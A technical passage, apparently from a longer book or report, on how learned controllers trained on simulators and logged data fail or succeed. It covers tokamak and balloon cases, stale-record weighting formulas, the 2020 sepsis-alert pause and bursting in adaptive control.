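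The learned controller then had to follow a series of rising β_N targets. It raised the power and reached them, but slightly overshot the last one and began to oscillate. The plasma then suffered a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement. The team later found a bug in the set-up that, when beam use was high, changed the beam power by more than the controller had requested, and they think this may explain the oscillation. In a separate shot, the controller tracked the rotation targets poorly.

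One shot can't show how much the simulator contributed to the failure. The bug was in the machine's set-up, and a model fitted to older logs could not have included it. When the team replayed the shot in simulation, however, many of the simulated plasmas never reached a β_N of 2.5, and the controller kept adding power. The model may have learned that confinement usually fails around that value. The reward counted only the distance from the targets, so it did not directly discourage adding power. The team had no time to test existing controllers on the same set-up, but thought those controllers would probably have tracked β_N more reliably.

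### Balloons trained on historical winds

Loon, an Alphabet company that closed in 2021, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. The balloons could not propel themselves sideways, so to stay near a point on the ground they moved up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. Bellemare and colleagues described a learned controller for this task in *Nature* in 2020. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) is an account of the work by Loon's chief technology officer. The controller trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours.

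The designers expected the simulated winds to be wrong. Balloons measure the wind only where they are or have been, and forecasts for other altitudes are unreliable. In *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary published with the *Nature* paper, Osprey explains that the team added random noise to a historical record of global winds. This exposed the controller to a range of plausible winds around each recorded one. A separate safety layer checked the controller's commands in flight.

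In July 2019, one balloon with a learned controller flew over Peru near another that used Loon's hand-designed system. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. Loon then flew a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, at a site where the hand-designed system was known to work very well. The learned controller stayed within 50 km of the target more often and used less power. The hand-designed system tended to head straight for the target and overshoot, while the learned controller drifted more passively within range. Loon then moved the learned controller into regular service.

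These results are much better than the tokamak's, probably in part because the tasks differ. A balloon has almost no effect on the wind, so a simulator can replay recorded winds for any policy. Plasma responds to the beams, and a log records its response only to the settings that operators chose. A data hall has both kinds of variable. A simulator can replay old weather and server loads for a new controller, but not old aisle temperatures, because the controller affects them.

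The flights also took place in favourable conditions. Osprey notes that the equatorial stratosphere has the necessary variety of winds for only months at a time, and that disturbances from higher latitudes probably helped during the campaign. He expects the system might struggle elsewhere.

In later research, simulated balloons fly in generated winds. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) presents a public simulator in which a network fitted to historical data produces the wind forecasts, and a noise model then alters them. This avoids distributing large amounts of wind data, but any pattern the network fails to learn is missing from the simulated history.

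### Robots trained in learned world models

Robotics researchers now often use a *world model*, a network that predicts what a robot will measure or see after each action. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes a world model that generates video, so training can start from a single camera image. The team used it to improve a policy that follows instructions in everyday language, then tested the policy on a real robot through a public evaluation service. They report that the policy performed better there when they trained it on new instructions, images with added distracting objects, and an image from the test robot.

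The model has to suit the robot. *WorldSample* (2026) found that a model pretrained on general video predicted poorly for the target robot until it was adapted with that robot's own episodes. Training on both real and generated experience then produced higher success rates than the baselines and needed less real training. The saving in training time was less consistent on harder, longer tasks.

*Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) reports a small test of how performance changes as conditions move further from those in training. A robot had to align a wrench with a nut, using controllers that had never trained on the real machine. On the object size used in training (size 5), the new method succeeded in 23 of 31 trials and an earlier method in 19 of 31. On size 3, which was new, they succeeded in 12 and 11 of 15 trials, and on size 1, also new, in 5 and 3 of 15. The difference between the methods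 could easily be chance, but both did much worse on size 1. If the size numbers follow physical size, the controllers coped with a modest change and mostly failed with a larger one.

The fastest learning on hardware comes from a system that repeatedly refits its model to new data. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish et al., 2026) describes the system, which controls the Mini Wheelbot, a small one-wheeled robot that falls over without constant control. The robot records real driving, a computer refits the model and trains a new policy in simulation, and the robot drives with that policy to collect more data. The system simulates long episodes but stops each one where the model becomes unreliable. After a total of 11 minutes of real driving, the policy raced substantially better than a standard model-predictive controller.

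### Randomising the simulator

Robot builders often use *domain randomisation*, which means training a controller on many versions of a simulator, each with different friction, mass or delay, so that it doesn't depend on a single estimate. In *Bridging Offline Design and Online Adaptation in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, Matni, Pappas and Recht compare it with two alternatives for linear systems. A controller designed for the single best estimate performs well if it is stable, but is unreliable when data is scarce. A controller designed for the worst system compatible with the data is reliable but too cautious. They find that domain randomisation, which minimises the average cost over all the compatible systems, gives both reliability and good performance.

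The benefit depends on the range. Return to the hall where each extra point of fan speed removes b degrees, and suppose the controller adds k points for every degree above target. The excess heat x then becomes

x′ = (1 − bk) · x.

The excess fades if 1 − bk lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the temperature swings past the target. Suppose training picks the k that minimizes the average squared excess after one step, ignoring the cost of electricity. If b varies evenly between 0.08 and 0.12, the best k is 9.87. If b varies evenly between 0.08 and 0.24, the best k is 5.77. The table gives the share of the excess that remains after one step in halls with different true values of b.

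| True b | Trained on 0.08 to 0.12 | Trained on 0.08 to 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.31 |
| 0.14 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.22 | −1.17 | −0.27 |

The controller trained on the narrow range still works at 0.14, just outside that range. At 0.22 its corrections are too strong, and an error of one degree grows to nearly five degrees in ten steps unless the fans reach their limits first. Training on the single value 0.10 would give k = 10, so training on the narrow range instead makes hardly any difference in a hall this far outside it. The wider range includes that hall, but a controller trained on it corrects errors much more slowly in the ordinary hall, where 42% of the excess remains after one step instead of 1%.

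Choosing the range is therefore a large part of the work. Frauenknecht and colleagues call it tedious to find a range that makes a controller robust without making it too conservative. A range also covers only parameters that the simulator has. If the simulator omits exhaust air flowing back over the racks, varying b may not reproduce the effect of that airflow at low fan speeds.

### Using less of the simulation

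The other common remedies limit how much a controller learns from doubtful predictions. The simplest is to keep simulated episodes short, starting each from a real recorded state and stopping after a few steps. If a simulator misplaces 0.5% of the probability at each step, the total misplaced can reach 2.5% after five steps and 39% after a hundred. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) found in *When to Trust Your Data* that, in a simulated pole-balancing task, a standard method needed more real trials when its simulated episodes lasted ten steps instead of one. However, short episodes can miss delayed harm. If slower fans overheat the servers after an hour, the overheating appears only after 12 steps. In a five-step episode, the controller must rely on a value estimate for what follows, with the extrapolation errors described earlier.

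A more selective method fits several networks to resampled versions of the same data and measures how much they disagree. Disagreement is usually small where data is plentiful and large elsewhere. Training can then reduce the reward in proportion to the disagreement, much as Wanjari's method did for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, for a simulated four-legged robot, a policy trained without a penalty earned more reward in the world model but entered more uncertain states. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the policy's performance in the model and in the physics simulator that stood in for reality, but lowered its reward in the model. The paper also compared two ways of training the world model. In one example, one version stayed coherent over 160 predicted steps while the other collapsed,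 but policies trained in the two did not clearly differ.

The Wheelbot system measures uncertainty by how much its networks disagree. It ends a simulated episode if the uncertainty at one step exceeds a limit, or if the total since the start exceeds a second limit, so episodes can run long where the networks agree. Frauenknecht and colleagues also describe a method that treats entering an uncertain region as a failure and trains a filter to replace actions that would lead there. They report about a hundredth as many failures during learning as with methods that only limit expected harm, but the filter has no strict guarantee.

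These methods treat disagreement between networks as a sign of error. But networks trained on the same log can agree and still be wrong, particularly if the log lacks an important variable or the networks are too simple to fit the real dynamics. The tokamak team's networks were overconfident as a group even though the team had trained them to be diverse.

Li and colleagues instead filter simulated transitions by distance, discarding any whose state and action lie too far from every real one. The permitted distance grows as real data accumulates. Because the filter removes transitions individually, later parts of an episode can be kept if they return to conditions close to the real data. In simulated benchmarks, this method needed fewer real trials than the standard one, even without a set of networks. The designer still has to choose a distance measure, which raises the same difficulties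 as it does when looking up past cases.

Filtering out simulated episodes that are far from the logged data makes sense for a fitted model, whose predictions there have little support, but it would remove much of the benefit of a hand-built simulator. Meta simulated weather that had never occurred at its buildings to fill that gap in the logs, and a strict distance filter would delete those episodes.

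### Correcting the simulator with real data

Real episodes can show where a simulator is wrong, and they are most useful when they come from the new controller. Training will have steered that controller towards any conditions where the simulator's errors make its results look better, so it will operate in those conditions on the real system. In the fan example, a short run at 30% would reveal the missing exhaust air, but another year of data at 60% would not.

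Correcting a simulator with real data requires someone to allow a run on the real system. *WorldSample* and the Wheelbot project could do this because a small robot's failed attempt has minor consequences. In a data hall or a tokamak, the correction may come from the accident that the simulator was meant to prevent. The amount of data a run yields also depends on the system's speed. The Wheelbot adjusts its motors at a high rate, so 11 minutes of driving contain many transitions. The data hall that Zhan and colleagues controlled updates its readings every two to five minutes, so it would produce at most five transitions in that time.

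## Records that have gone out of date

A *stale transition* was correct when it was logged, but the system no longer behaves that way. An example is a fan setting logged before the hall's filters clogged. Most of the safeguards described so far measure how much evidence a record contains, and a stale record can contain a lot. In the hot hall, 400 entries for high fans gave a margin of error of 6.8. That margin would be the same if all 400 dated from before the filters clogged, no matter how wrong the average had become.

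### How a correct record becomes wrong

Records can go out of date because equipment wears. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of factory transport systems whose carts run on bearings and rollers. Carts that do more work wear faster, so a record can be out of date for one cart and still correct for another. A factory usually has only one such system, so the controller has no unworn copy for comparison.

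New equipment suddenly changes a data hall's dynamics. If technicians fit a stronger fan, a controller that relies on old records underestimates the cooling and wastes electricity. A worn fan is more dangerous, because the controller then overestimates the cooling and runs the fans too slowly. A change of users can also make records outdated, since a new tenant's servers may heat a different part of the hall even if the total load stays the same.

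Whether a change of season makes a log entry stale depends partly on which variables the log includes. If it includes outdoor temperature and humidity, a winter entry isn't stale in July, because it describes a different state. Without those variables, winter and summer entries appear to show the same action in the same state with different results.

The right way to treat old entries depends on whether the change is permanent, gradual or recurring. After a permanent change, such as a replacement pump, the old entries stay wrong. During a gradual change, entries become less accurate as they age, so last month's may still be good enough. If the change recurs, old entries become correct again, and a controller that has deleted last summer's data must spend the next summer relearning how the system behaves in hot weather. Filters undergo both gradual and recurring change, since they clog over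 months until someone replaces them.

Some records also go out of date when only the policy changes. For example, the method in *Policy as Data* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, 2026) stores estimates of how much better each action was than the policy's average, and these go out of date as the policy improves.

### How much weight to give old data

Fresh data gives an unbiased but noisy estimate because there is little of it. Old data is plentiful, but it describes the system as it was before it changed. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026) works out this trade-off for estimating a single number.

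Here, that number is the drop in aisle temperature after a standard increase in fan speed. The log has n_o old observations and n_f fresh ones, each with noise of variance σ². The true drop has changed by M degrees since the old observations were made. The controller averages each group, then gives the old average a weight of β and the fresh average a weight of 1 − β.

Only the old average is biased, so the combined estimate is off by βM on average. The two averages also have random errors, with variances σ²/n_o and σ²/n_f. Adding the squared bias to the variance gives the expected squared error:

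E(β) = β²M² + β²σ²/n_o + (1 − β)²σ²/n_f

The error is smallest where the derivative with respect to β is zero, that is, where

β(M² + σ²/n_o) = (1 − β)σ²/n_f.

Solving for β gives the best weight on old data:

β* = (σ²/n_f) / (M² + σ²/n_o + σ²/n_f)

The table shows results for σ = 1 degree, 900 old observations and 100 fresh ones. Pooling means weighting all 1,000 equally, so the old data has a total weight of 0.9.

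| Change M | Best weight on old data | Squared error with best weight | Squared error with pooling | Squared error with fresh data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.204 | 0.010 |

If nothing has changed, discarding the old data makes the squared error ten times larger. If the drop has changed by half a degree, keeping the old data makes the squared error about twenty times larger than using only the fresh data, and raises the typical error from 0.1 to 0.45 degrees.

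A designer who doesn't know M can't calculate the best weight. A simpler policy is to train only on the newest w entries. Let N be the number of entries in the whole record, ρ the share of them that are stale, and ρ_w the stale share within the window. Compared with using everything, the window reduces the squared error by

(ρ² − ρ_w²)M² − σ²(1/w − 1/N).

The first term is the bias that the window removes, and the second is the extra noise from having less data. If the window has a smaller stale share than the whole record, the two terms are equal at

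M* = σ · √[(1/w − 1/N) / (ρ² − ρ_w²)].

For a window that contains exactly the 100 fresh observations, M* is √(0.009/0.81), or about 0.105 degrees. Forgetting helps if the change is larger than that.

With this window, the formula simplifies to M*² = σ²(1/n_o + 1/n_f), which is the variance of the difference between the two averages. Discarding the old data therefore starts to make the estimate more accurate when the change is about as large as the random error in measuring it. An engineer who waits until the change reaches the conventional two standard errors, 0.21 degrees here, would keep the old data too long, because pooling then has a squared error of 0.037, nearly four times that of fresh data alone.

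Clearing the record immediately after a change can also be a mistake. With only five new observations, clearing it is worthwhile only if the change exceeds 0.45 degrees, so even a change of 0.4 degrees would not yet justify it.

If the window has the same share of outdated entries as the whole record, there is no break-even point, and discarding older entries only adds noise. This can happen when changes recur. For example, if a hall alternates daily between two kinds of behaviour, last week's log has about the same share of wrong entries as last year's.

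Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out how the policy adapts, how a neural network fits the data, and how the mix of data shifts during training. The formula also treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although overestimating the cooling is more dangerous in a data hall.

### Full history or recent data

The team used a simulated walking robot to test whether the trade-off appears in actual control. The learning program, DreamerV3, fits a world model to stored transitions and uses it to train the policy. It continues to do this while the robot walks. One version trained on the full history, and another on only the newest 10,000 transitions, or about 20 episodes.

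Within each run, all the versions started from the same partly trained program. The dynamics changed after 40,000 frames of simulation, and the team averaged the return over the next 90,000 frames. They repeated this with five random seeds. The permanent changes were halved actuator gain (how strongly the joints respond to commands) and the complete loss of one actuator. In the recurring case, the gain alternated between half and full strength every 20,000 frames.

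The table includes a third version, which kept a deliberately varied selection of past experience.

| Change | Full history | Newest 10,000 | Varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One actuator lost | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Gain halved and restored repeatedly | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Forgetting helped after permanent changes and hurt in the other two cases. The window lowered the score by 201 points when nothing changed and raised it by 146 when the gain was halved. On these figures, an operator who always kept the window as a precaution would benefit overall only if such a change affected more than about 58% of comparable periods. The varied selection had the highest average after every change, but its lead was well within the margin of error in two of the three cases, and it lost 120 points when nothing changed.

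The team also gave less weight to transitions that the current world model predicted badly. The results stayed close to those for the full history in all four cases, so prediction error alone did not identify the stale entries well enough to help.

The team measured how well age identifies stale data as the probability that a random stale transition is older than a random fresh one. This probability is 1 after a permanent change, but it averaged 0.54 in the recurring case, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The team then varied how often the original gain returned. As the measure fell from 1.00 to 0.53, the window's effect went from a gain of 146 points to a loss of 287. The link between age and staleness may not explain all of this, because changing the length of the cycle also changes how long the robot practises under each condition.

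The window's effect also depended on the size of a permanent change. In a second set of runs, the window still lowered the score by 154 points when the robot lost 40% of its gain, and it began to help only at a loss of 50%. At that loss it raised the score by 68 points, less than half the 146 points in the first set, so the size of the benefit is uncertain even for the same robot and the same change.

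A random sample of 10,000 transitions from the whole history did worse than the full history after both permanent and recurring changes. This fits the formula, since a random sample has about the same share of outdated transitions as the record it comes from. The window's smaller size alone therefore doesn't explain why it helped.

Clearing the record once, when a permanent change occurred, scored 425, compared with 288 for the window and 220 for the full history in the same runs. The experimenters knew when the change happened, but an operator may not. When the original gain later returned, clearing once scored 312 and the full history scored 487.

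A second simulated robot, modelled on a running cheetah, showed the same pattern. Forgetting raised the score by 184 points after the loss of an actuator, but lowered it by 126 under recurring change. With a second learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, forgetting lowered the score by a similar amount under recurring change, 123 points, but raised it by only 8 points after damage, with a standard error of 15. Yang and colleagues suggest that forgetting had little room to help after damage because TD-MPC2 still scored about 800 with the full history.

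Two tests used changes from an outside benchmark. Forgetting lowered reward by 222 points when joint damping rose and fell in a cycle. It raised reward by 94 points when ground friction declined steadily, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out no effect. The evidence that forgetting hurts under recurring change is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps after a lasting change. All of these tests measured reward in simulation, which doesn't show whether an old transition would cause an accident.

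### Noticing a change and deciding what to keep

In the simulations, the researchers knew which transitions were stale. To find out whether a robot could work this out from its own data, they estimated how strongly each joint responded to commands:

K = Σ (change in joint speed × command) / Σ command²

The sums run over one episode. If commands of a given size produce half the change in speed, K also halves. A standard statistical method divides the series of episodes wherever K shifts. This method could also trigger an alarm during operation, but here the researchers used it to choose training data.

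Their rule keeps only recent data if the estimated loss of response is at least 40% and the estimated probability that stale data is older than fresh data is at least 0.87. Otherwise the program keeps the full history.

In all five runs where the gain was permanently halved, the method located the change one episode after it happened, but the rule chose the better strategy, forgetting, in only three. In one of the other two, the estimated loss was 36% and the estimated age was 0.72, so both conditions failed. In the other, the estimated loss of 43% was large enough, but the estimated age was only 0.47, when the true value was 1.

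The rule chose the better strategy for 19 of the 24 saved histories, but a rule that never deleted anything might have scored about as well. Most of these histories involved recurring changes or a 40% loss of gain, and in those cases keeping the full history usually worked better. Some of the correct decisions were also partly luck, because the program got the age pattern wrong and kept the old data only because it underestimated the size of the change.

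The method worked backwards from completed histories, but an operator has to decide while the data is still arriving. The team set the thresholds on the same simulated walker they used to test the rule. The estimate of K can also drift even when the dynamics haven't changed, because it depends on how the robot is moving and what it touches.

### Letting old value estimates fade

Störck and colleagues avoid having to detect the change at all. Their program repeatedly picks random states and moves the value estimates there slightly towards a fixed baseline b:

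Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + ηb

Here η is the forgetting rate. Ordinary learning keeps correcting the estimates for states the controller still visits, while the estimates for other states fade. In episodic control, by contrast, stored values never fall.

Suppose the estimate for medium fans in the hot hall is −2, and the program applies the rule 100 times with η = 0.01 and no new data. About 37% of the old estimate remains. With a baseline of b = −10, the estimate falls to −7.1, and the controller becomes less likely to choose that setting. With b = 0, the estimate rises to −0.7, so the setting looks better than before. Every reward in the hall is negative, so a baseline of zero is optimistic and encourages the controller to try actions it hasn't taken for a long time. That may be useful in a simulation, but a live hall needs a baseline low enough to discourage such trials.

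The paper also gives a bound on the error. Let D be the distance between the baseline and the true current value. Let ε be the estimate's error when real data last updated it, and let Δ be the most that the true value can change in one step. After τ steps of decay without new data,

error ≤ [1 − (1 − η)^τ] · D + (1 − η)^τ · (|ε| + Δτ).

The bound is a weighted average of two possible errors, one from relying on the baseline and one from relying on the old estimate, so it is smallest when the program relies entirely on whichever is better. With ε = 0.5 and Δ = 0.01, for example, an estimate could be wrong by 10.5 after 1,000 steps, so a baseline known to be closer than that would give a tighter bound. The method forgets gradually because designers usually don't know which is better.

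The team tested the decay on six simulated tasks, three with drifting dynamics and three in which the rewards switched. The algorithm with decay outperformed the original in every task. It had the best average rank among the methods compared, but the difference was not statistically significant. PPO, which learns only from its latest episodes and so has no stale transitions to train on, ranked second. It did best on three tasks but failed to learn one and deteriorated late in another.

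The decay also improved results in tasks that did not change, so part of its benefit may be unrelated to staleness. The stale transitions remain in the record, and the program can still train on them. The designer must also generate realistic states at random, which is difficult with 80 related sensor readings because a random combination might pair a full server load with a cold exhaust.

### Forecasting the change

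If a change follows a trend, old data can help predict the present. In *From Real-Time Optimization Techniques to an Autopilot for Steady-State Processes*, a thesis on optimizing industrial plants, Papasavvas (2021) proposes treating time, in effect the plant's age, as one more measured input so that the model can learn how the plant's behaviour changes. Engineers set roughly how long the plant takes to change noticeably, or the program estimates this from the data.

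Suppose each extra point of fan speed removed 0.100 degrees in the first month of a log, and that this figure has fallen by 0.002 every month since. After twelve months, the average over the log is 0.089, but the value for the next month is 0.076. A model that includes the date can fit the trend and predict 0.076. If technicians replace the filters that month, however, the true value returns to 0.100 and the forecast is too low. The controller would then overcool the hall, which is safer than undercooling it.

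Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, forecast sensor errors instead. In their setting, the dynamics stay the same, but each sensor is off by an unknown amount that differs between episodes. If a thermometer reads two degrees low, the log may still describe the hall correctly, but the controller will look up the wrong state.

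Their program combines two sources of evidence. A general forecasting model predicts the next offsets from earlier ones, which become known only at intervals, as they might after a scheduled recalibration. The program also uses changes in the readings within an episode, because a constant offset b cancels out:

(s₂ + b) − (s₁ + b) = s₂ − s₁

A network trained on the original log proposes states in which the recent actions would have produced those changes. For example, a robot in a maze that moves three steps north and then hits a wall must have started three steps south of a wall. Several positions may fit, and the forecast helps to choose among them.

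Ada and colleagues added offsets taken from real time series to standard offline benchmarks, and report consistent improvements over competing methods. The approach suits a data hall whose thermometers drift between calibrations. It would not correct for clogged filters, because the fans would no longer have the effects recorded in the original log, and the network could propose the wrong states.

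### Deleting entries that new measurements contradict

Sudden changes leave no trend to extrapolate. Papasavvas handles them with a "consistency monitor", a program that removes outdated results before the optimizer uses them. The simple version keeps only the latest n + 1 experiments on a plant with n adjustable settings, the minimum needed to estimate the effect of each setting. For the data hall, which has 22 settings, it would keep 23 experiments. After a sudden change, old and new results remain mixed until the plant has completed another 22 experiments.

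A more advanced version tests each new result against the old ones:

1. From the earlier results, the program predicts the new measurement, with an interval of two standard deviations on either side.
2. It calculates a similar interval around the actual measurement.
3. If the intervals overlap, it keeps the record.
4. If they don't, it assumes that the plant has changed and empties the record, though it can keep the latest experiment.

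Suppose the program predicts an aisle temperature between 23.4 and 24.6 °C. A measured range of 24.5 to 25.3 °C would leave the record intact because it overlaps the prediction, but a range of 25.0 to 25.8 °C would empty the record.

The test can empty the record by mistake. If both intervals are equally wide and the errors are independent and normally distributed, an unchanged plant fails the test about once in 200 experiments. Over 200 experiments, the chance of at least one false deletion is about 61%. A faulty sensor could also cause a false deletion. The test is weakest where the record has little data, because the predicted interval is so wide there that even a large change may go undetected.

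Deleting the whole record is also wasteful when only part of the plant has changed. A worn bearing in one cooling unit is little reason to discard data on the other ten. Yang and colleagues mention earlier research on local forgetting, which deletes only samples near the conditions that have changed. This suits uneven wear better, but it requires enough new data to identify those conditions.

The thesis tests the complete optimizer on a simulated chemical plant running at steady state. The monitor waits for readings to settle before comparing them, and in a hall where load and weather keep changing, readings may rarely settle for long enough.

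### Recording the conditions that change

No entries need to be deleted if the log records the conditions each was made under. For example, a log that includes the drop in air pressure across each filter can hold entries for both clean and clogged filters, and a model can learn the effect of the fans in each case.

Bhattacharyya, Chakrabarty and Banerjee (2026) provide theory for this approach in *Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity*. They estimate the probability of each next state given the current state, the action and a recorded *context*, such as filter pressure. The mix of contexts may drift or follow a pattern in time. Unlike many statistical methods, their estimator doesn't need the data to settle into a stable long-run distribution. They prove bounds on its error for a finite log, and on the performance lost by choosing actions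 with the estimated model.

Learning can still be slow. For one class of fairly rough dynamics, the bound on the squared error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fifth root of the number of entries. Extending a log from 180,000 entries to 18 million would reduce the bound by a factor of only about 2.4.

The theory also requires that the next state depend on the state, action and context according to the same rule throughout the log. If nobody records the filter pressure, the method would estimate a blend of the fans' effects in January and June, which might not be accurate for either month. The log still has no data on contexts that have never occurred before.

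### The sepsis alert switched off in 2020

One hospital case involves both new conditions and a changed population. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program, estimates which patients may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

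Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared patient and alert numbers three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each health system. The total number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Part of that increase came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left fewer and sicker patients. If only patients who would not have triggered an alert had left, the share would have risen to 14% with no extra alerts. The increase beyond 14% came from additional alerts. According to Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the pandemic also changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

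Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The model was also unreliable before the pandemic. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent validation on data from 2018 and 2019, in which the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. The change in patients therefore probably made an already weak model harder to use, but the case doesn't show that it made a reliable model unreliable.

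Gradual ageing of records can do much less harm. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested another sepsis predictor, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, it missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

Both programs only made predictions. At Michigan, staff still chose the treatment, and nurses who found the alerts excessive could report them. A controller that ordered antibiotics on the same evidence would have treated patients based on its errors until someone noticed.

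## Records the controller writes itself

A controller can keep its record current by adding every episode it runs, as Luo and colleagues' cooling controller did each day. But the controller then also determines what the record contains, because its policy chooses the actions and each episode adds only the results of those actions. The next policy learns from that record.

### Why some mistakes never get corrected

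Trying an overvalued action corrects the controller's estimate of it. But the controller avoids actions it undervalues, so it never records the results that would correct those estimates.

Suppose a hall's usual fan setting always earns −2, and engineers permit one new setting that earns either 0 or −3. The controller tries the new setting once, then keeps using it unless the setting's recorded average falls below −2.

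| New setting | Chance of earning 0 | True average | Chance that the controller drops it for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse than usual | 1 in 6 | −2.5 | 100% |
| Better than usual | 1 in 2 | −1.5 | 62% |

The average falls below −2 when bad results outnumber good ones by more than two to one. To track this, add 1 to a score for each bad result and subtract 2 for each good one. The controller drops the setting when the score reaches 1. With the worse setting, the score rises by half a point per trial on average, so the controller drops it after two trials on average. With the better setting, let p be the chance that the score ever rises by 1. Half the time the first result is bad, which is enough. Otherwise the score falls to −2 and has to rise by 1 three times, so

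p = ½ + ½p³,

which gives p ≈ 0.62. Once the controller has dropped the better setting, its recorded average stays below −2. After ten years of five-minute steps, the record could hold a million entries for the usual setting and a single one for the better alternative.

Retrying the dropped setting once a day would fix this, and half the time a single retry would be enough. If the setting is worse, a retry loses 0.5 on average, whereas missing a better setting loses 0.5 at every step, or 144 a day. The calculation changes when a bad result is an accident, such as the shutdown in the hot hall, which carries a penalty of 100.

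Undervaluing an action can also be dangerous. In the compressor example, a controller trained on the operators' log wrongly learns never to boost the fans. Over the next 1,000 hours the hall overheats 100 times, and the recorded overheating rate for not boosting rises from 1.1% to 5.8%. With more hours it approaches 10%, but the rate for boosting stays at 30% because no new boosting is recorded. The controller therefore never goes back to boosting. If boosting does no harm while the compressor is healthy, boosting all the time would cut the overheatings to about 40 per 1,000 hours. Pessimism would make the controller undervalue boosting even more.

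### How good regulation hides errors

Control engineers encountered the same loop in adaptive controllers, which re-estimate a plant's parameters as measurements arrive and act as if the latest estimates were correct. When these controllers regulate the plant well, their data cover a narrower range, as happened with the PID logs.

Return to the hall where x is the number of degrees above target and u the extra fan speed, and suppose the controller has to estimate a and b in

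x′ = ax − bu.

The true values are a = 1 and b = 0.1. As before, data gathered under u = 5x can't separate the two effects, because any pair with a − 5b = 0.5 fits the data perfectly.

Engineers call the missing ingredient *persistent excitation*. Let φ be the list of measured quantities that multiply the unknown parameters, here x and u. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) gives the condition as

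Σ φφᵀ ≥ αI,

where the sum covers any time window of a fixed length, I is the identity matrix and α is some positive number. In other words, the data must vary by a minimum amount in every direction within every window. With u = 5x, every φ is a multiple of (1, 5), so the data do not vary at all in the direction (5, −1). Good control also keeps x close to zero, which leaves little variation in any direction.

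Noise can then move the estimates along the line a − 5b = 0.5, because nothing in the data pulls them back. Suppose they drift to a = 0.6 and b = 0.02. A controller that aims to halve the excess heat at each step still calculates the correct response, (0.6 − 0.5)/0.02 = 5 points of fan speed per degree, and the hall runs normally. Then an operator asks it to remove the whole excess in one step. The right response would be 10 points per degree, but the controller calculates 0.6/0.02 = 30. The real hall now follows

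x′ = x − 0.1 × 30x = −2x,

so an error of 1 degree becomes −2, then 4, then −8, unless the fans reach their limits first. These swings supply varied data, from which the controller can recover good estimates. The hall settles, and the drift can begin again.

Engineers call these episodes *bursting*. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) showed that several widely known estimation algorithms can produce them. According to Espana and Praly (1993), Anderson suggested that a reference signal that is not persistently exciting causes bursting when there are random disturbances. The reference signal is the target the controller follows, and in a data hall it may stay the same for months.

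Other work from the period described related failures. *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) found that excitation plays a major role when disturbances combine with plant behaviour that the model omits. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) analysed a slow drift that makes the adaptation unstable. They called it a new phenomenon, not observed in feedback systems with fixed parameters.

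*Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves that an arbitrarily small disturbance can cause a burst. Suppose each point of fan speed removes 0.10 degrees, but for weeks the controller has moved the fans by only 0.1 points at a time. If a disturbance adds 0.005 degrees to the drop after each move, the controller records a drop of 0.015 degrees instead of 0.010 and estimates the effect at 0.15 degrees per point. When a heatwave requires 30 extra points, the controller expects a drop of 4.5 degrees and gets 3. The error of 1.5 degrees is 300 times the disturbance. It would have been the same if the moves and the disturbance had both been ten times smaller.

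This is a worst case, since the disturbance has to line up with the moves. But feedback makes some alignment likely, because the controller moves the fans in response to disturbances.

Wear causes the same problem without any disturbance. If filters clog while the fans hardly move, the new entries contain almost no sign of it, so a record can be out of date even if its latest entry is five minutes old. Tsakalis describes the estimator as "blind" to such a change. The error appears when the fans next have to make a large move.

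The usual safeguards limit how far the estimates can go. With a dead zone, the controller ignores prediction errors too small to distinguish from noise. Projection keeps the estimates within a plausible range, and leakage pulls them back towards a default. *Exponentially Stable Adaptive Control Under Semi-PE Condition* (2022) notes that these methods keep the estimates bounded but don't guarantee rapid convergence to the true values without persistent excitation. Tsakalis shows that dead zones lose their guarantee against large errors if the plant changes.

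*Composite Learning Adaptive Control under Non-Persistent Partial Excitation* (2024) presents a newer method that separates the directions in which the data have varied from those in which they haven't. The estimation error shrinks to zero in the directions with variation and stays the same in the others. In the example, the controller would learn that a − 5b = 0.5 and stop drifting along the line, but any initial error along that line would remain.

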